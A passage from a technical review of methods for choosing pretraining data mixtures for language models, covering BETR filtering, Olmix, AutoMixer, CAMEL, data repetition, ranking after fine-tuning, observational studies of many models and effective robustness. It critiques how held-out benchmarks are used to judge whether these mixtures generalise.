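Another possibility is that the reversal partly reflects familiarity with the tests rather than ability. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) addresses the problem that benchmarks rank models differently because some models are better prepared for a given test. It proposes fine-tuning every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing. If a little of this fine-tuning, applied to both the Core-targeted and Noncore-targeted models, closed the gap on Noncore, the Core-targeted model would mainly have lacked familiarity with those tasks. A gap that persisted would mean the choice of pretraining data had a more lasting effect.

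### Filtering and model size

The harm from selecting data for a narrow target may also depend on scale. The Apple team trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the Nemotron pool by Core-targeted score. The top 3% was best with little computation, the top 10% at around 10²² arithmetic operations and, by extrapolation, the top 30% beyond 10²³. The fitted best percentage to keep is 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is the number of operations, so ten times as much computation raises it by a factor of about 1.8. On the RefinedWeb pool the exponent was only 0.14, and the best percentage at 10²³ operations was still 10%.

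Datology AI, a company that curates training data, reports a similar pattern for the share of data from each domain, which is closer to the mixture problem. The best share of specialised data is larger in short training runs than in long ones, because a long run repeats the specialised text until the model overfits to it. Repetition can't fully explain the Apple result, where the shift appeared even without repeated data. The Apple team suggests that larger models can learn from noisier and more varied text.

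If so, lighter filtering and broader targets might let large models avoid the trade-off between specialisation and generality, as the team hopes. But the team chose the best percentages by Core accuracy alone. It would need to test the same models on the Noncore suite to find out whether lighter filtering also gives better Noncore scores at larger scales, or at every scale.

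## Tuning a mixture on small models and testing on held-out benchmarks

BETR selects individual documents to raise benchmark scores. Companies that train large models more often do this by weighting whole domains, with the help of proxy models. They fit a regression to the proxies' benchmark scores, use it to search for the best mixture, then train a larger model on that mixture and test it. If the test includes a few benchmarks that they left out of the search, they treat a gain on those as evidence that the mixture generalises.

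### Fitting and searching

Chen and colleagues, who built the Olmix framework, compared ways of carrying out each step, mostly with 24 web topics as the domains. Their preferred regression is a simplified form of the law that Ye and colleagues proposed. For a mixture with weights p₁, …, pₘ, the predicted loss on task *i* is

cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + … + aᵢₘpₘ)

Each task has m + 1 unknowns, so the fit needs at least m + 1 proxy runs. In practice the error came close to zero at about 3(m + 1) runs, or 75 runs for 24 topics. Fitting a separate curve for each task worked better than fitting one curve to the average of all tasks. The 1B models trained on the resulting mixtures scored 0.765 bits-per-byte with separate curves and 0.774 with a single curve.

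The regression's error varies between mixtures, so searching for the best prediction tends to select a mixture for which the regression overestimates how well it will do. In the Olmix experiments, the mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best 1B model. Chen and colleagues got a better model by adding a penalty of 0.05 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the mixture is from the natural distribution, even though this made the predicted score worse. *FastMix* trains a single proxy instead of many and adjusts the weights by gradient descent during training. To address the same risk, it rewards spreading the weights over many sources and adds some of the training loss to the validation score that it minimises.

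### AutoMixer

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an industrial version of the procedure. Poolside, which builds coding models, set the mixture for the first model, Laguna M.1, by hand. It concluded that this mixture repeated the best small datasets too often and divided the budget badly between sources. For Laguna XS.2, it built a tool called AutoMixer.

AutoMixer divides the corpus into more than 50 groups of datasets and starts from a hand-designed mixture x₀. Poolside draws about 60 random mixtures near x₀ and trains a proxy of about 0.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of each. It fits one regression for each of five abilities, which are coding, mathematical reasoning, STEM knowledge, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge. The chosen mixture x minimises

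−(w₁f₁(x) + … + w₅f₅(x)) + λ · KL(x‖x₀)

where fⱼ(x) is the predicted score for ability *j*, wⱼ is the importance that Poolside gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving x₀. A further rule caps the total distance from x₀.

One search needs at most about 2% of the arithmetic of the final run. Its 60 proxies use 3.6 trillion tokens, while XS.2 trained on more than 30 trillion and activates six times as many parameters per token as a proxy has in total. But 60 runs are few for more than 50 groups, since the Olmix rule would call for at least 150. When Chen and colleagues used about one run per domain instead of three, their mixture improved on the natural distribution by 10.8% instead of 12.2%, so a search with fewer runs may lose only a little. The comparison is loose, though, because AutoMixer uses a different kind of regression and stays near x₀.

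To test the result, Poolside trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. The table shows the change in each score relative to the hand-designed mixture.

| Skill | Relative change in score |
|---|---|
| Code, targeted | HumanEval+ +43%, MBPP+ +15%, CRUXEval input +54%, CRUXEval output +48%, MultiPL-E +27% |
| Code, held out | LiveCodeBench +39%, APTBench +35%, BigCodeBench +16% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K +41%, MATH +25% |
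| Exam knowledge | MMLU +5% |
| School science and everyday reasoning | ARC Challenge −6.8%, WinoGrande −1.4%, HellaSwag −1.3%, PIQA −0.9% |

GSM8K and MMLU were also targets. Poolside concludes from the held-out gains that the optimisation "generalizes meaningfully" and describes the losses in the last row as modest and unsurprising given its objectives.

### Near relatives of the targets

Results on the three held-out coding benchmarks rule out the possibility that the regression found a mixture that only suits some quirk of HumanEval+, such as the way it words its problems. Such a mixture would not have helped much on other benchmarks. Gains on the held-out coding tests average 30%, compared with 37% on the five targeted ones, so most of the improvement carried over to coding problems that the search never used.

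But all eight are tests of code. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ ask for short Python functions, BigCodeBench asks for Python functions that call software libraries, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. APTBench differs a little more, because it tests base models on steps from the work of software agents. A mixture with more or better code should raise scores on all of them. The mixture Poolside used for XS.2 is 30.6% raw code, 25.4% synthetic text and code, and 25.2% web text. That is a sensible corpus for a coding model, but a developer who wants to know whether it generalises would look at subjects other than code. The mathematics scores rose too, but mathematics text makes up 9% of the same corpus and GSM8K was a target. MMLU, another target, rose by only 5%, and scores on all four tests of school science and everyday reasoning fell.

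The ten coding and mathematics scores all rose and the four in the last row all fell, which is too regular to attribute to noise. A benchmark's subject predicted whether its score rose or fell, and being held out made little difference. The Apple team found the same pattern when it selected data for its Core benchmarks and did worse on many of the others.

AutoMixer could support a harder test with almost no new computation. It has a separate regression for each ability, so Poolside could set the weight for coding to zero, optimise for the other four abilities and train one more 3B model. Any rise in the coding scores would be transfer from data chosen for other purposes. Olmix has a regression for each task, so it would allow the same test.

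### Relative changes

Poolside gives the changes as percentages of the starting scores but not the scores themselves, so it is hard to tell how large the changes are. Base models of similar size differ widely on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+. In the tables of *Olmo 3*, OLMo 2 7B solves 16.3% of the problems and Olmo 3 7B solves 49.1%. A 43% rise would be 7 points for the first model and 21 for the second. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 7 points would be about 11 more solutions.

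Percentage changes make the losses look too small, because a model that guesses already gets 25% on ARC Challenge. If the 3B model scored 50% with the hand-designed mixture, a 6.8% fall would be a loss of 3.4 points, or 40 of the 1,172 questions, and 14% of its margin over guessing. Most of the gains that Wang and colleagues report for TiKMiX are smaller than 3.4 points. The coding tests have no such floor, since random text almost never passes, so a weak starting score makes any improvement look large. A table with +43% at the top and −6.8% near the bottom therefore exaggerates the difference between the model's gains and losses.

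### CAMEL

The basic procedure assumes that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. To address this weakness, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) include model size in their mixture law, CAMEL (*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*).

They picture a model as dividing its M parameters between hidden kinds of text. If kind *i* gets mᵢ parameters, its loss is Aᵢ/mᵢᵃ above the lowest possible value. Training minimises the sum of these losses, each weighted by ηᵢ, the share of kind *i* in the mixture. The minimum has

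mᵢ proportional to (Aᵢηᵢ)^(1/(a+1))

so doubling a kind's share increases its parameters by less than double (by 59% if a = 0.5). Putting this back into the loss and letting the exponents differ between kinds gives the law that they fit:

L(M) = C + K₁/(η₁^α₁ · M^β₁) + … + Kₖ/(ηₖ^αₖ · M^βₖ)

Because the βs differ, extra parameters reduce the loss on some kinds of text faster than on others, so the best mixture changes with model size. In one check, going from a small model to a large one reduced the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much as going from small to medium, compared with 2.4 times for mathematics. In these results, the optimal share of knowledge text grows with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code shrink.

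The experiments concern the last stage of pretraining, in which the model sees 20 billion tokens from five domains: English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge. Li and colleagues trained proxy models at six sizes on 11 mixtures each, made by raising or lowering one domain's weight by 20% from a reference mixture. These mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token. The proxies activate up to 150 million, while the target model activates 1.2 billion of its 55 billion. The team saved computation by training more mixtures at the smallest and largest proxy sizes and fewer in between.

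Li and colleagues targeted seven benchmarks and held out seven others. Five of the held-out benchmarks have a close relative among the targets. ARC Easy resembles ARC Challenge, MBPP resembles HumanEval, and CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, resembles C-Eval. MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems, and CMATH contains Chinese primary-school mathematics. Only HellaSwag and TriviaQA are clearly different from the targets. CAMEL's mixture had the highest average accuracy on the held-out group, but Li and colleagues describe its scores on individual benchmarks as competitive, which suggests that other mixtures scored higher on some of them.

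The scores on the seven held-out benchmarks had no weight in the choice of mixture, but they were part of the evidence that the method was sound. A second formula in the pipeline predicts accuracy on each benchmark from losses on more than 200 validation sets. Li and colleagues fitted it on all 14 benchmarks, including the held-out ones, and reported that it worked well on each. The fit is fragile because it estimates over 200 coefficients per benchmark from 80 saved models. The 20 models used to check it came from the same collection.

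Li and colleagues report absolute scores for the targeted benchmarks, which show where the gain comes from. In the table, the first average uses their weights for the seven targets, and the last column is recomputed from their scores without HumanEval. The model-size-agnostic method optimises the mixture on small models and uses it unchanged on larger ones. SODM is another law that accounts for model size.

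| Mixture | Weighted average | HumanEval | Weighted average without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 49.6 | 35.4 | 52.1 |
| Model-size-agnostic | 51.4 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 51.9 | 35.3 | 54.8 |
| SODM | 52.6 | 42.1 | 54.5 |
| CAMEL | 53.2 | 45.1 | 54.6 |

CAMEL leads the hand-designed mixture by 3.6 points, or by 2.5 without HumanEval. It solves five more of HumanEval's 164 problems than SODM, another automatic method, and this accounts for nearly all of its lead over SODM in the weighted average. Without HumanEval, the three fitted laws are within 0.3 points of each other, with the oldest slightly ahead. These results are good evidence for using a fitted law, but the evidence for choosing CAMEL over the other two depends on a small coding test.

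### Olmix and the Olmo models

Olmix has no held-out benchmarks. The method minimises average bits-per-byte over the 52 tasks, and Chen and colleagues report the same average. Their main result is an 11.6% reduction relative to the natural distribution after a series of changes to the corpus, which ended with 64 domains. After each change, they kept the relative weights of the unaffected domains fixed and recomputed the rest, which took 74% fewer proxy runs than starting again. Because the mixture was tuned on the same tasks, the 11.6% doesn't measure transfer to other tasks.

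The Olmo 3 team, which used Olmix, held out four benchmarks but applied them to finished models. An earlier report from the same project, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), recommends that all developers state which benchmarks they monitor during development and which they leave unseen. It found that gains on the monitored benchmarks largely carried over to the unseen ones. The scores in *Olmo 3* allow a similar check between generations. The table compares the 7B base models, with OLMo 2 first in each pair.

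| Skill | Monitored during development | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | average of code tests, 10.4 → 30.7 | LBPP, 3.1 → 17.1 |
| Mathematics | average of mathematics tests, 41.7 → 54.7 | DeepMind Math, 16.2 → 23.7 |
| Exam questions | average of STEM tests, 64.6 → 66.4 | MMLU Pro, 33.1 → 37.3 |
| Varied reasoning puzzles | none | BBH, 49.6 → 63.5 |
| Everyday scenes | HellaSwag, 82.2 → 77.7 | none |
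| Trivia | *Jeopardy!*, 70.8 → 60.4 | none |

The held-out gains are large and match the gains on the monitored tests skill by skill. But Olmo 3 7B is 4.5 points worse than its predecessor on HellaSwag and 10.4 points worse on *Jeopardy!*, and nothing in the held-out suite would reveal this. The held-out results alone would suggest that the model had improved across the board. The two generations also differ in much more than their data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mixture. It does show that a suite chosen to match the abilities a team is trying to improve can miss losses in others, much as AutoMixer's three held-out tests did.

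### Whether small models rank mixtures correctly

All of these methods depend on mixtures ranking in roughly the same order on small models as on large ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by training proxies of four sizes and a 1B model on the same mixtures and comparing the rankings by average bits-per-byte. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for proxies with 15, 30 and 60 million parameters, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. RegMix recommends proxies with 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found in its public code that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million, which would explain why RegMix works.

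If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that the proxy puts a random pair of mixtures in the right order about 86% of the time, and 0.73 means about 77%. That is more than good enough to reject bad mixtures, but the best candidates have similar scores and are harder to order than a random pair. The correlations also apply to the average of the targeted tasks. A proxy could rank mixtures well on that average but badly on a particular held-out benchmark, and Olmix did not check this.

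The Olmix correlations and the drift that Li and colleagues found are compatible, because a proxy can separate good mixtures from bad ones even while the exact optimum moves slowly with model size. In the CAMEL comparison, the mixture tuned on small models and used unchanged scored 1.8 points below CAMEL's. That gap is a rough estimate of the score lost by ignoring model size, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

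### Repeating scarce data

A small experiment usually differs from the real run in length as well as model size, and this can mislead badly. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best proportions for mixing a small high-quality dataset with FineWeb, a large web corpus. One of the small datasets was WikiText, 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a target run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, so the model trained on each article about five times.

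They then repeated the search with one sixteenth of the tokens, as a developer might to save money. In these shorter runs, the best mixture was 100% WikiText. The 232 million tokens covered the dataset only twice, so repetition did no harm and there was no reason to add lower-quality web pages. In the full run, the same mixture would repeat every article 32 times.

Shrinking the dataset along with the run reduces this problem. Zhou and colleagues kept only the first sixteenth of the WikiText documents, so a given proportion produced as many repetitions in the short run as it would in the full one. The best mixture from this experiment was within 10 percentage points of the true optimum, compared with 85 points without the correction. With abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, the error was 15 points with the correction and 70 without it.

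Another remedy is to run the uncorrected search at two short lengths and extend the trend in a straight line. This was as accurate, with errors of 9 points on WikiText and 13 on PubMed, but used 19% of the target run's tokens instead of 6%. The correction also failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. That model learned best from about 24 passes over WikiText, and a sixteenth of the dataset gave it too little text.

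For the smallest model, 24 passes over WikiText at the full length of 3.74 billion tokens means a mixture that is about 75% WikiText, five times the share that suits the 1.17-billion-parameter model. A small proxy can therefore suggest too large a share of scarce data even when it trains on as many tokens as the full-size model. How much repetition large models tolerate is still unsettled. Sedova, Seto and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found across more than 2,000 training runs that scarce data in a mixture can be reused 15 to 20 times, with the best number depending on the size of the dataset, the amount of computation and the size of the model.

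AutoMixer is exposed to this problem because its proxies train on 60 billion tokens and the final model on about 500 times as many. If a group has 50 billion tokens and a weight of 1%, a proxy trains on about 1% of the group and Poolside's 3B test model on less than a third, while the final model goes through it six times. Poolside reduced the risk by rephrasing text from small datasets to enlarge them, and its search stays near a mixture that people designed for a long run. But neither the proxies nor the 3B test would show harm from repetition.

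Olmix limits how many times a mixture can repeat a domain's data, usually to four passes, and applies this limit during the search. Chen and colleagues calculate the limit for long runs of 1 or 6 trillion tokens, but they test the mixtures on 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens. If a domain reaches the four-pass limit at 6 trillion tokens, those models see only about 7% of its data. The limit keeps the final run within a range that earlier work considers safe, but the tests do not measure whether it is the right limit.

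Zhou and colleagues judged mixtures only by loss on held-out text from the high-quality datasets. A mixture with more web text might do better on benchmarks, or on web text itself, so their optimum applies only to that loss. They ran most configurations once. In the five they repeated with three random seeds, the loss varied by at most 0.0085, too little to affect the main result.

### After fine-tuning

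Developers compare mixtures by training base models on them, but people use models that have had further training. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixtures rank the same after that further training. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures. Each mixture combined one of three web corpora with code and curated text, and the web text made up 25%, 45% or 65% of the total. They fine-tuned every model on the same set of instructions and measured accuracy on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

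For each benchmark they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before and after fine-tuning. The average was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, the mixture that is ahead before fine-tuning stays ahead in about 66% of pairs for the smaller models and 70% for the larger ones, compared with 50% by chance. A small lead for a base model is therefore weak evidence that its mixture will still be ahead after fine-tuning.

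The correlations behind this average vary widely between benchmarks. The mixtures' rankings on science and commonsense benchmarks held up fairly well after fine-tuning. WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and MultiRC had correlations below 0.3 at both model sizes. For the 240M models, WinoGrande had a correlation of −0.31, so the mixtures that did best before fine-tuning tended to do worse afterwards. Some of this is probably noise, because models this small score close to guessing on several of the tests, and noisy measurements correlate weakly even if the underlying abilities persist. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.59 on a single benchmark has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the averages are more reliable than the results for individual tests.

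None of the 20 benchmarks tests code or mathematics, the skills that AutoMixer improved most. Its advantage in code may shrink after fine-tuning. About 85% of the tokens in Poolside's supervised fine-tuning come from agents working on coding tasks, so a model with a weaker pretraining mixture would get plenty of the practice it lacked. In the DoGE experiments, fine-tuning on the target source removed most of a better mixture's advantage on arXiv, but much less of it on web text. Poolside compared the hand-designed mixture with AutoMixer's only on base models. Applying the same fine-tuning to the 3B models trained on each mixture would show how much of AutoMixer's gain on LiveCodeBench remains, and whether its loss on ARC Challenge does too.

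## Comparing many trained models

Almost every study described so far trained new models to compare mixtures. A study can use less compute by collecting existing models, recording each one's mixture and benchmark scores, and looking for patterns. Such a study can cover far more sizes and mixtures than one team could train. But the models also differ in architecture, training length and age, and nobody controlled those differences.

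### Estimating what each domain contributes

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, collected 52 models with published mixtures and between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training text into eight domains (web, code, mathematics, science, books, encyclopaedias, legal text, and questions and answers) and scored the models on 11 benchmarks. They start from a scaling law, the formula that the Apple team also used for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

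L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

This law treats all tokens alike. To take account of the mixture, they multiply the last term by one factor per domain:

(u₁D)^(−γ₁u₁) · (u₂D)^(−γ₂u₂) · … · (u₈D)^(−γ₈u₈)

Here uₖ is domain *k*'s share of the mixture, so uₖD is the number of tokens it supplies. The coefficient γₖ has a separate value for each benchmark. When γₖ is positive, text from domain *k* lowers the loss on that benchmark faster than the basic law predicts, and when it is negative, the loss falls more slowly.

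More than half of the models solve no HumanEval problems, so Hamidieh and colleagues use bits-per-byte for the five benchmarks with written answers. They also convert all scores to ranks before fitting, so the coefficients give a direction and a relative size but don't translate into points of accuracy. The table shows the coefficients for three benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

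| Training domain | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Questions and answers | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Science | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Web | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Encyclopaedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

Mathematics helps the coding benchmark almost three times as much as code does, which would be a remarkable case of transfer. The pattern is the same on MBPP, the other coding benchmark, where the coefficients are +1.44 for mathematics and +0.59 for code. Hamidieh and colleagues also fit a version of the model with a coefficient for each pair of domains, to capture gains that appear only when both are in the corpus. The coefficients for code paired with science and code paired with mathematics are strongly positive, while mathematics and books interfere with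 each other.

On models left out of the fit, the formula's median R² for ranked scores across the 11 benchmarks is 0.906. The scaling law that ignores the mixture reaches only 0.41 on HumanEval and 0.20 on MBPP, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for the new formula. Adding the coefficients for pairs raises the median only to 0.912. The older law of Ye and colleagues, with terms for model size and token count added, does about as well at the median (0.910) but much worse on its worst benchmark (0.55, compared with 0.87). The evidence that the mixture matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

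### Few mixtures behind many models

A formula can predict well even if its coefficients misstate the effect of each domain. The 52 models have only about ten distinct mixtures between them, and 13 share the mixture of the Pile. Hamidieh and colleagues find that two kinds of variation account for 95% of the differences between the mixtures. One is the share of code, and the other is the combined share of books, science and legal text, which tend to rise and fall together. This is too little variation to determine the separate effects of eight domains. The fit includes a penalty that keeps coefficients small, and this penalty affects how the fit divides an effect among domains that vary together.

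The coefficient of science text on ARC Challenge, for example, is −0.54. This is more likely due to other differences between the models than to science text slowing the learning of school science. The models with a lot of science text are the ones trained on the Pile, which include the oldest models in the set, while most of the others trained mainly on web text. Among models with at least a billion parameters, the coefficient shrinks to −0.18.

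The large coefficients for mathematics have a related weakness. Mathematics never makes up more than a few percent of any of these corpora, so even a modest difference in scores requires a large coefficient. The best evidence comes from 30 of the 52 models, which belong to DataDecide, a controlled experiment that compares models of the same sizes trained on one corpus and on versions of it without code, without code and mathematics, or without certain other sources. In these models, coding scores improve more slowly when code is missing.

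Hamidieh and colleagues then tested the coefficients on new models, with 30 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens and 150 million parameters trained on 5 billion. For each of the three benchmarks in the table, they built the mixtures that the formula predicted to be best and worst, each with 50% from one domain, 40% from another and 2% from each of the rest. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. On HumanEval, the larger models scored 0.72 bits-per-byte with the predicted best mixture, 1.06 with the predicted worst and 0.87 with equal shares of each domain (lower is better).

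Most developers would have ranked these mixtures the same way without a formula, since the best mixture for HumanEval was mostly mathematics and code and the worst was mostly books and encyclopaedias. The comparisons with equal shares were less consistent. At 30 million parameters, the predicted best mixture for IFEval did worse than equal shares, and at 150 million, the predicted worst mixture for GSM8K did better. None of the runs tested the most interesting claim, that mathematics helps coding more than code does, because the HumanEval mixture had plenty of both. Training one model on 50% mathematics and little code, and another on 50% code and little mathematics, would test it.

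### A study of 92 base models

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used a looser method on a larger set of models. They documented 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and trained decision-tree regressions to predict each model's benchmark scores. One regression used only the number of parameters and training tokens, and the other could also use details of the architecture and data. Many developers don't publish their mixtures, so Liu and colleagues also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorted these by domain. Where the true mixture was known, the share of web-like text in these samples correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in training.

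The extra details reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3% on MathQA and 28% on LAMBADA. On HumanEval the error fell from 8.1 points to 6.9, and on ARC Challenge from 4.4 to 3.7. These errors are still several times larger than the one- or two-point gains that mixture papers usually report, so the regression is useful for finding broad patterns but can't rank two similar mixtures.

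The clearest pattern is that models with more than 20–25% code in their corpus tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and LAMBADA, so Liu and colleagues suggest 15–25% as a compromise. Hamidieh and colleagues' formula could not have produced such a compromise, because for a single benchmark it always gives the largest permitted share to the domain with the highest coefficient. The resulting mixture therefore depends heavily on the cap on each domain's share.

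Liu and colleagues also checked their findings by training models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The results mostly agreed with the regression, which had suggested about 8% code for language tasks alone and 15–25% for language and coding together. The regression had also predicted that more web text would lower performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Accuracy followed that trend, but a score based on loss was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%.

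Confounding affects this study too. A team that puts a lot of code into its corpus usually wants a coding model and makes other choices with that goal in mind, and the effects of those choices can appear in the regression as effects of the code. Popular recipes also change over time, and developers decide which models to release. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and treat their findings as hypotheses for controlled experiments. Used that way, an observational study takes little compute and helps researchers choose which mixtures to train.

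### Scores that rise together

Scores from many models also show how closely benchmarks are related, which affects how to interpret any split into in-domain and out-of-domain suites. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) scored 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the next best combination, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

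Studies of other models found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, averaging 0.82. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grouped benchmarks into categories such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same group and 0.68 between benchmarks in different groups. Whether two benchmarks cover the same subject therefore makes surprisingly little difference to how similarly they rank models.

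Gains on two suites are therefore not independent findings. If scores are roughly normally distributed and two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.82, a model that beats another on the first will also beat it on the second about 81% of the time. Given an in-domain gain, readers should expect an out-of-domain gain from any model that is better overall.

These correlations probably overstate the problem for mixture studies. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. Mixture studies compare models of the same size and training length, which removes much of this shared variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that principal component analysis treats all variation, including measurement error, as shared between benchmarks, so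 the percentages above are rough. The first component may also be explaining less of the variation over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. This is weak evidence because the later group had only four models.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which draws on 39 benchmarks, the first component explains only about half of the variation. A smaller second component separates models that are good at computer tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics, with Anthropic's Claude models at one end and OpenAI's GPT models at the other.

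The article offers two explanations for the large first component. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at the same time. Benchmark scores look about the same in either case. Controlled mixture experiments can help distinguish these explanations, because they add one kind of text at the expense of others and leave the rest of the recipe unchanged. The Apple team's experiment did this, and its Core and Noncore scores moved in opposite directions.

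### How the training data moves the line

If scores on two tests are closely related, most models will lie near a line or curve when one score is plotted against the other. A model that generalises unusually well should be off that line, on the better-scoring side. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied which training choices can move a model off the line. They compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers of nine benchmarks, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models with different architectures, sizes and training corpora.

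For models trained on one corpus, the two losses follow a curve of the form

L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E values are the lowest losses that training on this corpus can reach, and K and κ are constants to fit. Versions from early and late in training lie on the same curve, and so do small and large models. Changing the context length or the optimiser settings made almost no difference, and changing the architecture or tokeniser made little. Changing the pretraining corpus shifted the curve substantially.

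The shift can be very large. The table compares two 417-million-parameter Llama models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational pages. Lower losses are better.

| Test | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five text collections | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average over benchmarks | 4.04 | 4.78 |
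| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| ARC Easy | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA | 3.96 | 3.76 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models predict ordinary text equally well on average, but the FineWeb-Edu model has a much lower loss on exam questions and the C4 model does slightly better on everyday situations. Comparing mixtures by the relation between two scores therefore makes sense, because the mixture is one of the few choices that can change that relation. The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. FineWeb-Edu transfers far better than C4 from ordinary text to MMLU, but slightly worse to PIQA.

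### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, which is how far a model scores above such a line, comes from research on image classification. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and on new sets of photographs that differ from it in natural ways. Models that score higher on ImageNet generally score higher on the new photographs too.

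To measure the distance, researchers first convert each accuracy *x* to its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), because the relation is closer to a straight line on this scale. A line through a set of baseline models then gives an expected out-of-domain accuracy for any in-domain accuracy. For example, if the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a model with 80% in-domain accuracy has a logit of 1.39, so its expected out-of-domain logit is 0.89, or an accuracy of 71%. If it scores 75%, its effective robustness is about 4 points. The 2020 paper found that most techniques designed to make models more robust left them on the line. The main exceptions among the most accurate models had trained on much more data, although extra data did not always help.

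The measure becomes unreliable when models have trained on different data, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using a newer version of ImageNet as the out-of-domain test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the in-domain test was the original ImageNet, and the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. Models do relatively badly on an in-domain test that does not match their training data, which lowers their expected out-of-domain score and makes their actual score look high by comparison.

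Shi and colleagues use two in-domain tests, one for each kind of training data, and fit a plane instead of a line. Most of the differences then disappear. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. To use this method, researchers must know what every model trained on, and the two in-domain tests must be closer to each other than to the out-of-domain test. The method also needs many models. Shi and colleagues used more than 100 for each comparison with ImageNet.

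Text studies that compare mixtures have the same problem, because each mixture is different training data. In the Apple results, the earlier estimate of about minus four points for the Core-targeted model treated Core as the in-domain suite. If Noncore is the in-domain suite instead, the same model looks robust. It scored 66.5 on Core, compared with 63.3 for the model trained on unfiltered data, and both models scored 44.2 on Noncore. Both results reflect the Core-targeted model's specialisation in Core.

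### A line through the TiKMiX baselines

The TiKMiX results are a good test of whether effective robustness can determine transfer in a typical mixture paper. Wang and colleagues report eight mixtures, six of them baselines. Across the six baselines, the average in-domain and out-of-domain benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.63. Adding the two TiKMiX models raises the correlation to 0.88 because they score higher on both.

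The least-squares line through the six baselines is

expected out-of-domain score = 47.57 + 1.43 × (in-domain score − 40.26)

The slope has a standard error of 0.87. Using logits would change almost nothing over such a small range of scores. TiKMiX-M averages 42.94 in-domain, which gives an expected out-of-domain score of 51.4. Its actual score is 49.6, which is 1.8 points below the line. TiKMiX-D is 2.0 points below it. Taken at face value, these gaps mean that both models transfer worse than the baselines.

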